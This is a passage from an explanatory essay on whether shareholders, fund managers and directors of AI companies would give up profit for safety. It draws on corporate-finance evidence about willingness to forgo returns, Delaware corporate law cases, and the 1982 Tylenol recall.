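*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) argues that index funds will do little about climate change, partly because they often can't influence companies that insiders control. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94 percent of the value of listed coal, oil and gas companies was in companies where insiders owned more than 20 percent of the shares. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna 2021) found that index funds concentrate their environmental campaigns in countries where most companies have no controlling owner. This objection applies fully to Anthropic, whose founders can outvote its other shareholders on most matters.

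Tallarita also objects that when a disaster kills people or ruins small businesses, index funds lose money only to the extent that it hurts the large companies they own. The companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) got only 8 percent of their revenue from India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, where 52 percent of the world's people live. An AI accident that hurt mainly poor countries would barely affect such a portfolio.

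Tallarita's point about investors' impatience applies to AI too, but less strongly. He imagines a fund that owns 1 percent of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. If the fund discounted that damage at 7 percent, the stock market's usual return, it would pay at most $55 million today. At the 2 to 3 percent that many experts recommend for society, it would pay $1 billion to $2 billion. If an AI accident threatened the same damage in ten years, the fund would pay up to $5.1 billion at 7 percent and $8.2 billion at 2 percent.

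The most serious problem for AI may be that one manager runs many different funds. Tallarita simulated a cut in emissions in which oil companies lost $1 trillion and all other companies gained $1.2 trillion. In the simulation, State Street's fund for the 500 largest American companies gained $2.6 billion, but its much smaller energy fund lost $4.2 billion. The law requires managers to run each fund for its own investors, so State Street could not simply sacrifice one group for the other. A manager with both a technology fund and an index fund would face the same conflict over AI.

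Even a broad index fund may hold so much AI stock that it would lose money from safety measures. Suppose companies that profit from AI made up 40 percent of an index. If safety measures lowered their value by a tenth, the other companies would have to gain almost 7 percent for the fund to break even. AI companies' directors also don't have to protect such funds' wider holdings. A Delaware court declined to make Meta's directors put diversified owners first, though directors may consider those owners' interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024).

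### Why selfish owners may still refuse

Both arguments, like the altruistic one, depend on what owners believe about the danger. In the index fund example, the delay pays only if it lowers the chance of the $10 trillion accident by at least 0.23 percentage points. People who buy AI shares may be more optimistic about AI than most, although some may buy them out of fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a model in which AI shares are worth more because they protect households against losing their income to AI.

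Investors can also benefit from safer AI without paying for it. If index funds force an AI company to be careful, someone who owns only banks is protected and loses nothing. Hedge funds are the best at running campaigns against companies, but they own few other shares. Coffee warns in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism* that a hedge fund leading such a campaign would lose money when the target's share price fell and couldn't make it back elsewhere. Gordon expects index funds mostly to vote on other investors' proposals, since their low fees leave little money for campaigns. It is therefore unclear who would lead one.

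Shareholders who plan to sell soon have another reason to refuse, because they may never see the financial gain from a delay. The AI company's share price drops as soon as the company announces the delay. The $50 billion benefit, spread over a stock market worth $60 trillion, would raise other share prices by less than 0.1 percent, and only if other investors believed that the danger had fallen. Shareholders who sell would still keep their better odds of survival.

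Fund managers gain even less than their clients. If an index fund charges 0.05 percent a year, a $1.35 billion gain for its investors adds $675,000 to the manager's annual fees, which might not cover the cost of a fight with a large company. Managers who pick shares are often judged against other funds or the market. A catastrophe would hurt competing funds too, so it might not change a manager's ranking. But a manager who held more of the AI company than competitors did would fall behind them as soon as the company announced the delay.

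## How much return have investors given up when they had the choice?

Investors have often had the chance to accept a lower return to support a cause, usually the climate, public health or poverty reduction. Economists have used investors' fund choices, the prices they paid and their answers in experiments to estimate how much return they were willing to give up. The estimates range from zero to almost 4 percentage points a year.

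### Venture funds with a second purpose

The highest estimate comes from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies. Some, known as impact funds, tell investors they aim to do good as well as make money. One builds care homes for the elderly, and another backs firms in North Texas that women or minorities own or manage. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 ordinary venture funds that started between 1995 and 2014. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less, after adjusting for size, industry, region and starting year.

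A low return doesn't prove that investors agreed to it, because they may have hoped for more. So Barber and colleagues also looked at the moment of choice. They estimated the return that an investor could have expected from each fund, mainly from how the manager's earlier funds had done, and then examined which funds about 3,500 investors picked. If one more point of expected return makes people somewhat more likely to invest, and the impact label has three times that effect, the label is worth three points of return to them. In symbols,

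*willingness to pay = δ / β*

where *δ* is the effect of the label on the choice and *β* is the effect of one more point of expected return. By this method investors knowingly gave up 2.5 to 3.7 points a year.

The weak part of the method is the estimate of *β*, because nobody observed the returns investors expected. Errors in the estimated returns make investors seem to care less about money than they do, which inflates the estimate of how much return they gave up. Barber and colleagues corrected for this statistically and still found, under varied assumptions, that investors placed a clear positive value on the label.

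Foundations and development organisations, whose job is to do good, gave up 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points of return. Investors under political or regulatory pressure gave up 2.3 to 3.3 points, but they had selfish reasons too. American banks, for example, have to show regulators that they serve local communities, and investing in an impact fund can help them do it. Part of the return these investors gave up bought them goodwill, so it was not a true sacrifice. Investors gave up less where the law restricted investing for non-financial reasons, as it does for many American pension plans.

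### Index funds and green bonds

Few savers ever buy into a venture fund, but many choose between index funds, some of which select companies by environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria and leave out coal or weapons. In *Demand for ESG*, Baker, Egan and Sarkar (2022) tracked the money flowing into American index funds from May 2019 to December 2023. They compared funds of the same type to estimate how much more investors would pay in yearly fees for an ESG fund.

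In 2019, investors were willing to pay an extra 3 basis points a year (0.03% of the amount invested) for an ESG fund. This premium peaked at 17 basis points in 2020, turned negative in 2022 and reached minus 33 in 2023. On a $10,000 investment, investors would have paid an extra $17 a year in 2020 but wanted a $33 discount in 2023. The premium rose and fell more among institutions than among individuals. European investors started with a higher premium than Americans, and theirs was still strongly positive in 2023.

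Some people may have bought ESG funds to make more money rather than to support a cause, and these figures don't separate the two motives. Baker and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Riedl and Smeets in which responsible investors expected lower returns and higher fees. They also cite a later survey, run with the fund company Vanguard, in which the average investor expected an ESG portfolio to trail the market by 1.4 percentage points a year, but those who owned ESG investments expected to beat it. The collapse after 2022 may therefore reflect lower expectations of profit as well as less interest in the cause.

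Green bonds allow a cleaner test, because the buyer knows what she will be paid. American cities and states often sell a green bond, which funds environmentally friendly projects, on the same day as an ordinary bond with the same repayment date and backing. *Where's the Greenium?* (Larcker and Watts, 2019) compared the yields on such pairs and found an average difference of 0.01 basis points. The yields were identical in 88 percent of the pairs. Larcker and Watts thought investors would be most likely to accept a lower yield in this market, because wealthy individuals own many of these bonds and can afford to give up some return.

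*The Emerging Greenium* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2023) extended the comparison to 2022 with 1,027 pairs and found that after 2018 buyers accepted yields 2.3 basis points lower on green bonds. That would save a city $23,000 a year on a $100 million loan.

But buyers who pay almost no premium may still care about the environment. A city might have built the same water plant without the green bond, in which case paying extra for the bond achieves nothing. Li and colleagues found a premium of 8 to 20 basis points where buyers had less reason to suspect that the green label made no difference, such as when the green bond and its ordinary counterpart paid for different projects. An AI company that tried to raise money cheaply with a safety pledge would have to convince investors that it would behave differently without their money.

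### Refusing to own a company

Investors also give up returns when they avoid profitable companies they disapprove of. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) covers American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies from 1965 to 2006. Even with tobacco excluded, shares in these companies returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. Institutions owned 23 percent of the average alcohol, tobacco or gambling company and 28 percent of comparable ones. Universities, pension plans and banks accounted for the gap, while mutual funds and independent advisers (including hedge funds) did not own less of these companies.

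Hong and Kacperczyk also found that investors valued these companies 15 to 20 percent lower than others, relative to measures such as book value. If investors applied the same discount to reckless AI companies, a $1 trillion company would lose $150 billion to $200 billion in value. That is more than the most expensive version of the 90-day delay considered earlier, so caution could leave shareholders better off.

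But disapproval may explain only part of the discount. Hong and Kacperczyk point out that these companies face more lawsuits, and investors want a higher return for that risk. Baker and colleagues cite a later study by Blitz and Fabozzi that concluded the link between sin stocks and high returns was incidental.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that selling shares barely affects the return investors require from a company. When some investors sell, others have to hold more of those shares than they otherwise would. They accept this only at a lower price, which gives them a higher return for holding a less balanced portfolio. But large groups of "clean" and "dirty" shares mostly rise and fall together, so the extra risk is slight and buyers require only a very small discount.

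A textbook model of risk and return gives a rough idea of the size. Suppose a fraction *f* of all invested money avoids dirty companies, which make up a fraction *d* of the market and have a correlation of *ρ* with the rest. If dirty shares are about as volatile as the market, their required return rises by roughly

*m × d × (1 − ρ²) × f / (1 − f)*

where *m* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Berk and van Binsbergen put *f* at under 2 percent and *d* at about a quarter. With an *m* of 6 percent and a correlation of 0.93, the formula gives 0.4 basis points. Their own calculation gives 0.44.

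An increase of 0.44 basis points would cost a $1 trillion company about $440 million of its valuation, or 0.04 percent. One of the researchers said in a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview, *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, that even a trade group's generous count of ESG money raised the effect to only 8 basis points. That would cost the company about $8 billion, compared with $23 billion for the mildest 90-day delay. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that more than 80 percent of the market would have to take part to give companies a strong reason to change.

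They also looked at the index followed by Vanguard's social index fund, the largest in the world. When the index added or dropped a company because of its ESG record, the company's share price hardly moved. This is hard to reconcile with the discount on sin stocks unless lawsuits explain much of that discount, or far more investors avoid casinos than avoid other companies with poor ESG records.

Berk and van Binsbergen think socially minded investors would do better to keep their shares and vote, or to fund useful projects that would otherwise lose money. In AI, funding such projects would mean paying for safety work that no profit-seeking investor would finance.

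### Do investors pay more to do more good?

*Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested whether real investors would pay more for a sustainable investment if it did more good. They were willing to pay a substantial amount for sustainability, which Baker and colleagues put at 45 basis points for a fund that lowers carbon emissions. But the investors did not pay significantly more when the investment did more good, and neither did people who specialise in impact investing.

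Participants felt good about choosing a sustainable investment regardless of how much it achieved. *Do Investors Care About Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier presentation of the experiment, reported that investors with stronger positive feelings offered more for each ton of carbon dioxide saved. Investors' own estimates of what it costs to save a ton had no significant influence on their offers. When they could compare several sustainable investments, they were influenced by which achieved more rather than by how much each achieved.

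Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger experiment with 1,219 German savers, reported in *Financing Climate Protection*. Multiplying the climate benefit by ten only modestly raised the amount savers would pay, and their response depended partly on how the information was presented.

Insensitivity to scale matters a great deal for AI, because the case for costly precautions rests on how large the harm could be. Under the voting rule of Broccardo and colleagues, a shareholder who weighs the harm needs very little altruism to vote yes, because her vote could do so much good. But if she will pay only a fixed amount, say $50, to feel she did the right thing, her vote depends only on her own loss. If she owned 0.001 percent of the company, she would reject the $10 billion precaution because it would cost her $100,000, whether it prevented $30 billion of harm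 or $30 trillion.

A saver with $100,000 in an index fund that has 2 percent of its money in the AI company would lose $46 from the mildest 90-day delay, so she might accept it. But she would be equally happy with a 90-day delay that made nobody safer. A company with shareholders like her could satisfy them with cheap, visible gestures and skip the expensive measures that matter most for safety.

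In one experiment, however, the amount of good a company did affected what people would pay for its shares. Jean-François Bonnefon and co-authors had people bid for shares in companies that gave money to charity or took money from it. People bid about 70 cents more for every extra dollar per share that a company gave. Dollars given to charity are probably easier to compare than tons of carbon dioxide, which may explain the different result. But the participants bid just as much when the charity would get the money whether or not they bought the share, so they seemed to care about owning a good company rather than making a company better.

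An investor who wants to own a good company can be content with one that was already careful, and has no particular reason to accept a loss to make a reckless company change. She may also misjudge how much effect her money has. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10 percent among ordinary investors and 2 percent among academic experts, whose most common answer was zero.

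Results were more encouraging in a real vote, which Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets reported in 2021. A Dutch pension fund let its members decide whether it should press companies harder on social and environmental goals. About two thirds were in favour, and support held up among members who expected the policy to reduce returns. But members voted only on whether to adopt the policy, so the result doesn't show how large a loss they would have accepted.

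### The retreat of the fund managers

Most savers have no such vote, because fund managers cast it for them. Around 2020, several large managers seemed ready to use those votes for social ends. BlackRock, the largest, backed more than 45 percent of environmental and social proposals at company meetings in 2020–21, but 4 percent in 2023–24 (Roe 2026, *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed*). Overall voting support for such proposals fell by about half. More of the later proposals came from opponents of ESG, but Roe considers them too few to explain BlackRock's drop.

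The law professor Mark Roe blames politics. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, had argued that companies should take on social problems because governments were failing to. Roe replies that shareholders have room to step in when a government is too dysfunctional to do what voters want. But if an industry has blocked the law, or voters don't want to pay for it, the same opponents can oppose the shareholders too.

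Roe thinks this is what happened with the climate. The oil industry opposed a carbon tax, and so did drivers who didn't want to pay more for fuel. Roe cites an estimate that the average American family would pay at most a hundredth of the social cost of carbon to reduce emissions. BlackRock began pressing companies to do what Congress had refused to require. In response, some oil states began withdrawing pension money from BlackRock in 2022, and Texas called fund managers to a hearing. Vanguard left a climate alliance shortly before the hearing, and Texas excused it from appearing.

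In 2023 Fink wrote that asset managers should not be "the environmental police". BlackRock left its climate alliance in January 2025. In early 2026 Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle a lawsuit brought by Texas and other states, and promised not to push companies to cut emissions in any particular way.

A change of president can't explain the retreat, because the campaign grew during Donald Trump's first term and collapsed under Joe Biden, whose administration sympathised with it. But Roe's account is compatible with a simpler financial motive. As politicians accused BlackRock of wasting pensioners' money, savers may have believed them and moved their money elsewhere. Baker and colleagues measured a fall in demand for ESG index funds, which is consistent with that.

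Roe accepts that private campaigns sometimes succeed where politics has failed. Social movements have changed public opinion after early defeats, and Roe suggests that investors might have achieved more by seeking modest changes quietly or by finding better allies. But companies can now block shareholder proposals more easily. The Daily Signal's *The Great Corporate Governance Realignment* (2026), an opinion piece critical of ESG, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission announced in November 2025 that it would stop advising companies on which proposals they could leave off the ballot, and would not object if a company claimed to have a reasonable basis for excluding one.

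If Roe is right, shareholder pressure on AI companies could last where lawmakers want more caution but are too slow or divided to require it. Where lawmakers have refused to require it because the industry lobbied them or voters want the products, fund managers who push for caution can expect retaliation. Fewer voters might object than did over carbon emissions, since delaying a model launch doesn't raise fuel prices. But AI companies would have as much reason to fight back as the oil industry had.

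### What the figures imply for a $1 trillion company

If investors accepted a 9 percent return instead of 10, the $1 trillion company in the first example could give up $10 billion of its $100 billion yearly profit without its share price falling. The table shows the same calculation for each measurement, assuming all the company's investors behave like those in the study.

| Evidence | Return given up each year | Yearly profit the company could forgo |
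|---|---|---|
| Impact funds, 1995–2014 | 2.5 to 3.7 points | $25 billion to $37 billion |
| Experiment with a low-carbon fund | 0.45 points | $4.5 billion |
| American ESG index funds, 2020 peak | 0.17 points | $1.7 billion |
| Green municipal bonds after 2018 | 0.023 points | $230 million |
| Green municipal bonds up to 2018 | 0.0001 points | $1 million |
| American ESG index funds, 2023 | −0.33 points | None; investors would want $3.3 billion more |

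The mildest 90-day delay cost such a company a one-time $23 billion. To keep the share price from falling, investors would have to accept a return about 0.23 percentage points lower from then on. The investors in the low-carbon experiment would have accepted that, and those in impact funds would have accepted a reduction ten times as large. Buyers of ESG index funds would have accepted slightly less than the required reduction, even in 2020. If the delay also left machines idle and lost customers to a rival, at a total cost of $91 billion, investors would have to give up about 0.9 points. Only the impact fund investors would have given up that much.

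But impact investors are scarce. The 159 funds raised about $130 million on average, or some $21 billion in total, which would buy 2 percent of the company. Other investors would have to own the remaining 98 percent, and the share price would depend mostly on what they were willing to pay. The highest figure in the table is therefore a better guide to how a small private AI company might find patient backers than to how a giant listed one would fare.

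The figures are also unstable. Americans' willingness to pay for ESG index funds fell from its peak to well below zero in three years, and an AI company might need its shareholders' patience for much longer. Most of the choices involved small sums. A saver who pays $17 a year for an ESG label has not shown that she would give up a tenth of her retirement savings, and an AI founder could lose billions.

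None of these studies concerned AI. Investors might give up more to avoid a disaster that could kill them than to avoid investing in casinos, or less if they doubted that one company's caution would make any difference. The studies of funds and bonds also measured how much return people would give up on their own, which takes more altruism than voting. Someone who wouldn't accept a yield even one basis point lower on a green bond could still reasonably vote for a delay.

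## Does the law let directors give up profit?

Hart and Zingales expect companies to drift towards pure profit-seeking partly because many directors believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. This belief matters because directors, not shareholders, usually decide when an AI company releases a model. If the directors were right about the law, a board could not delay a dangerous model if doing so would lower the share price.

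An American company follows the corporate law of the state it chooses as its legal home. Most large companies, including Anthropic, have chosen Delaware, but the most famous case about profit comes from Michigan.

### Henry Ford's dividend

The Dodge brothers supplied parts for the first Ford cars. Henry Ford couldn't afford to pay them, so he gave each brother 5 percent of the Ford Motor Company, according to Financial History (2022). They received large special dividends until 1916, when Ford stopped paying them. He said he would use the money to expand, hire more people and make his cars cheaper, and the brothers sued.

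Ford could have argued that cheaper cars would eventually make shareholders richer, but he declined to make a business case, as Bainbridge (2023) notes. In Linda Kawaguchi's account of the trial, a lawyer asked Ford whether he knew of any law about doing people good by making cars, and Ford replied that he didn't know very much about law.

In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. The judges added that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". People still quote this remark as proof that directors must maximise profit, but Rhee (2023) considers it gratuitous. The same judges let Henry Ford build his new plant, although they believed that charitable motives had influenced him. They said that judges are not business experts and couldn't tell how the expansion would turn out.

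In *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), the law professor Einer Elhauge argues that the dividend order had little to do with charity. He points out that the company was keeping more cash than the expansion needed. Ford may have wanted to lower the share price so that he could buy out the Dodges cheaply, and he did eventually buy their shares. On this reading, the ruling forbids a controlling owner to hoard spare cash at the other owners' expense. It also forbids directors to treat shareholders' profit as a by-product of some other purpose, but it allows them to cut prices or build a factory for partly charitable reasons.

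### Why judges rarely overrule directors

American judges leave most business decisions alone under the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company. A shareholder can overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it. Otherwise the court upholds any decision that has a rational business purpose.

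Elhauge illustrates the rule with a 1968 case about the Chicago Cubs baseball team. Every other team had installed lights to play at night, when more people could come. Philip Wrigley, who owned 80 percent of the Cubs, refused. A shareholder sued, alleging that Wrigley had admitted he didn't care whether lights would make money, and that he objected because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case because a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt attendance or the value of the team's property. The judges didn't ask whether Wrigley had refused for that reason or whether such losses were likely.

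In *Comment on Elhauge*, Donohue writes that a manager with good lawyers can protect almost any decision by giving the appropriate reasons. A board that delayed an AI model could say that an accident might bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke harsh regulation. Avoiding those harms might be worth much less than the delay costs, in which case the board would be sacrificing profit, but a court would not compare the two amounts.

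Delaware judges distinguish between the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, and the standard of review, which is the test a court applies to what they did. The standard of conduct is close to the popular belief. Laster (2024) wrote in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and may help other people as a means to that end. But the standard of review is so lenient that a director who gives up some profit for the public good will rarely lose in court unless she says openly that shareholders will never benefit.

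### What Craigslist's owners could not do

Two directors of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, did say something close to that. The site let people post nearly everything for free and charged only for some job and apartment listings. The two directors, founder Craig Newmark and chief executive James Buckmaster, owned most of the company and ran it largely as a community service. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4 percent of the shares in a deal worth $32 million. The agreement allowed eBay to compete with Craigslist, and in 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States.

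Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. They then adopted a poison pill that stopped eBay from buying more shares or selling its whole stake to one buyer. They also offered new shares to any owners who gave Craigslist the first chance to buy their existing shares. Both men accepted and eBay declined, so its stake shrank to 24.9 percent. A third measure changed board elections so that eBay could no longer choose a director by itself.

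In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) cancelled the poison pill and the new shares but left the election rules in place. Because directors can use a poison pill to protect themselves, he applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule. Newmark and Buckmaster had to show that they were responding reasonably to a real threat. They said they wanted to protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler found no proof that this culture made money for shareholders and concluded that they had really wanted to punish eBay.

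Chandler wrote that he admired the craigslist directors' wish to serve communities. But he held that they had to promote the company's value for all its shareholders, because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money.

The ruling bars directors from using a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects making shareholders richer. It did not make Craigslist charge for more advertisements, and Chandler noted that the two men could preserve its culture as long as they held a majority. In both this case and Ford's, the controlling owners lost because of how they had treated a minority shareholder, but they kept the business policy that had cost money.

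The case still gives directors of ordinary companies a reason to hide their motives. A board that delays a model to protect the public is safer in court if it says the delay will protect the company's reputation. This makes true sacrifices of profit harder to find in company documents.

### How much profit can directors give up?

Elhauge thinks directors don't need to pretend, because the law has always given them some freedom to sacrifice profit. In 2005 no state's statute made profit the only purpose of a company. Every state let companies give to charity, and thirty let directors consider groups such as employees, customers and the community. Elhauge adds that courts couldn't remove this freedom without abolishing the business judgment rule, because they would have to decide for themselves which decisions make the most money.

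He also thinks directors should have this freedom. Laws always miss some harmful conduct, and a person who runs her own business may still avoid such conduct because of her conscience or her neighbours' disapproval. Shareholders of a large company feel little of this pressure, because they are far away and often don't know what the company is doing. Managers do feel it, and a strict duty to maximise profit would require them to ignore it, so companies would behave worse than individuals.

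Elhauge suggests letting directors give up no more than about 10 percent of existing profits. He admits that any number is arbitrary, but this one matches the traditional religious tithe and the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts at the time. Delaware's Supreme Court had also approved a company's $50 million gift towards a museum, which was just under 9 percent of its $574 million income. Under Elhauge's limit, a company earning $100 billion a year could spend about $10 billion on safety.

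The limit covers cuts to existing profits, not refusals to earn more. In Elhauge's example, a timber company that has never cleared whole forests doesn't have to start, even if that would raise its profits by 20 percent. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have more freedom to keep a new model off the market than to withdraw one that already earns much of its income.

Delaware's judges have since rejected the argument that directors may openly give up profit. Chandler wrote that concern for other people must eventually produce value for shareholders, and Laster took the same view. Elhauge's argument about the business judgment rule still holds, because neither judge proposed to check whether an ordinary business decision is profitable. A Delaware director can probably sacrifice a modest amount of profit as long as she doesn't describe the decision as a sacrifice.

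### When the company is for sale

Directors lose most of this freedom when they sell control of the company. The rule comes from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's directors had approved a sale to the investment firm Forstmann Little, partly because it promised to support the value of the company's notes. They also gave Forstmann advantages over a rival bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the directors had decided to sell, they had to seek the best price for shareholders and could not favour the noteholders.

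Elhauge explains that departing directors no longer have to worry about customers, lenders or the next shareholder vote, so the law has to restrain them instead. The law still leaves them a little discretion to give up profit. In the sale of RJR Nabisco, the board accepted a bid that its bank valued at $108 to $108.50 a share over one valued at $108.50 to $109. The court treated the two bids as substantially equal and let the board consider other interests.

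If the same margin applied to a $1 trillion AI company, its directors could give up perhaps $10 billion to choose a more careful buyer. They could not accept $950 billion in cash from a careful buyer if a reckless one offered $1 trillion. They could still refuse to sell to either, provided they believed the company was worth more on its own.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by becoming a public benefit corporation. Delaware requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Its directors can therefore say they are delaying a model to protect the public, even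 if shareholders will lose money.

Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet the balancing duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and avoid decisions that no person of sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty under these provisions to the people whose interests they weigh, so someone harmed by an AI model couldn't sue the directors for balancing those interests poorly and would have to rely on other laws.

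Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. While Anthropic was private, its shareholders needed the full 2 percent, which would be worth $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. Now that its shares trade publicly, they need only $2 million worth. Shareholders could argue that the directors cared too little or too much about safety, but the lenient test would make either case hard to win.

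This corporate form lets directors give up profit but doesn't require them to. A board that considered the danger and released the model anyway would probably also have met its duty. Anthropic has added a trust that elects most of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms.

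### The lawsuit against Meta's directors

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued to make the company's directors give up profit in some cases, which the public benefit form only permits. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that invest across the whole market. McRitchie argued that the directors therefore owed them duties as diversified owners, and had to stop raising Meta's profits in ways that harmed the rest of the economy. He pointed to reports that Meta had put user engagement ahead of teenagers' mental health, and noted that it spent $44 billion on share buybacks in 2021 but cited only $5 billion in safety spending.

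McRitchie also argued that the business judgment rule should not apply. Meta required its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its shares, and he said this gave them a conflict of interest with diversified owners. If the court had agreed, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were fair.

Laster dismissed the case in 2024. He found that directors owe duties to shareholders only as owners of that particular company. In the Revlon case, for example, many noteholders were probably shareholders too, but the directors still couldn't favour their interests as noteholders. As a lower-court judge, Laster couldn't overturn such precedents.

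He wasn't persuaded that the law should change either. Drawing on work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he warned that duties to diversified owners could hurt the public, because an investor who owns all the firms in an industry might gain if those firms produced less and charged more. But he noted that a company's founders could write duties to diversified shareholders into its charter. So index funds that would gain from a cautious AI company can ask its directors to be cautious and can vote for caution, but they can't sue to require it unless the charter gives them that right.

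### Promising away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous relative to the world economy, and argues that American corporate law would allow this. The promise is a useful test of the law because the gift could be far larger than any that courts have approved.

Suppose a company promises to give away 20 percent of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. If it earned $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $400 billion, or 13 percent of its profit. If its directors instead waited for the profit to arrive before deciding to give away that much, they would exceed Elhauge's limit and would struggle to show that shareholders could gain $400 billion worth of goodwill.

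But if directors made the promise ten years earlier, when such a year had a 1 percent chance, its expected cost would be $4 billion, or about $1.5 billion in present value at a required return of 10 percent. They could plausibly say that the promise would attract staff and reassure governments. A company could also sign alone, avoiding the antitrust questions that an agreement among rivals might raise. The business judgment rule would probably protect the decision, although no court has ruled on such a promise. If the promise were a binding contract, later directors would have to keep it even if it had become very expensive.

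### What restrains directors more than the law

For most decisions about AI safety, directors' own incentives do more than the law to keep them from giving up profit. Elhauge lists several, including pay in shares, competition for customers, the need to raise money and the risk that shareholders will vote them out. He thinks these pressures are more than enough to prevent excessive generosity in most cases. Leo Strine, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, warned in an essay based on a 2011 lecture that societies endanger the public interest when they forget that for-profit companies will seek profit.

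A director's financial incentive depends on how much stock the director owns. The mildest 90-day delay lowered a company's value by 2.3 percent. An outside director with $750,000 of shares would lose about $17,000. Mark Zuckerberg, whose Meta shares were worth $67.6 billion according to the court's opinion, would have lost about $1.6 billion. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's votes, so an outside director who insisted on a delay he opposed would risk her seat. She would have much less reason to fear a lawsuit, because she could tell the judge that the delay was good for business.

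## Which firms gave up profitable business, and what did it cost?

A board that turns down money for the public's sake usually says that doing so is good for business, so an outsider has to look at the figures to find out whether shareholders lost anything. Six decisions by large companies come up often as examples of putting people before profit. Managers or controlling owners made all six without a shareholder vote, and the other shareholders tolerated them.

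### Johnson & Johnson recalls Tylenol

Between September 29 and October 1, 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson owned Tylenol, the leading American painkiller. The drug accounted for about 7 percent of the company's sales and 15 to 20 percent of its profits, according to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982). On October 5 the company recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country.

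Johnson & Johnson's national recall came five days after the first reports, although in the legend the company acted at once and ignored the cost. Its chairman, James Burke, wanted to recall all the Extra-Strength capsules earlier, but the FBI feared that this would encourage the poisoner, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) feared that it would alarm the public. The FDA dropped its objection after an apparent copycat poisoning in California.

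The recall cost about $100 million before tax. The New York Times (1982) reported a charge of $50 million after tax, and Moore reported that quarterly earnings fell to 51 cents a share, from 78 cents a year earlier. Dividing the after-tax charge by the 27-cent drop gives about 185 million shares. At $46.125 a share, the price on the night before the poisonings, the company was worth about $8.5 billion, so the after-tax cost to shareholders was 0.6 percent of the company's value.

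They lost much more on the share price, which fell by seven dollars, or about 15 percent, within days. By November 11 it was back at $47.125, but the stock market had also risen strongly. An event study estimates how news affects a share price after removing market-wide movements. Using this method, Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, put the loss at about 29 percent, or $2.31 billion. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, also found that the stock-market loss far exceeded the direct costs.

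The poisonings caused most of that loss, and the owners would have suffered it even without a recall. Tylenol sales dropped by 80 percent at first. In the company's surveys, 87 percent of Tylenol users knew that the maker was not to blame, but 61 percent said they were unlikely to buy the Extra-Strength capsules again. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) recounts that the advertising executive Jerry Della Femina predicted the Tylenol name would disappear within a year.

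An owner who cared only about money would probably have approved the recall. If Tylenol earned 15 to 20 percent of the profits of an $8.5 billion company, it was worth roughly $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. A $50 million recall would pay for itself if it raised the chance of saving the brand by about four percentage points. Tylenol did recover, but the recall alone was not enough. *Brand Names* (Maloney, 1999) summarises Mitchell's finding that a year of advertising to win customers back cost about as much as the stock-market loss.

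The company later sued its insurers to recover the cost of the recall, although it had decided that recall insurance was too expensive and had told its own board for years that it had none. Barry (1986), in *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co.*, rejected the claim. The judge accepted that the main motive for the recall had been moral, but also found "strong business reasons" for it. Tylenol would have lost much of its market if the company had not acted quickly. The company also admitted that it would have been negligent if it had left the capsules on sale and more people had died, and the judge thought criminal charges might have followed.

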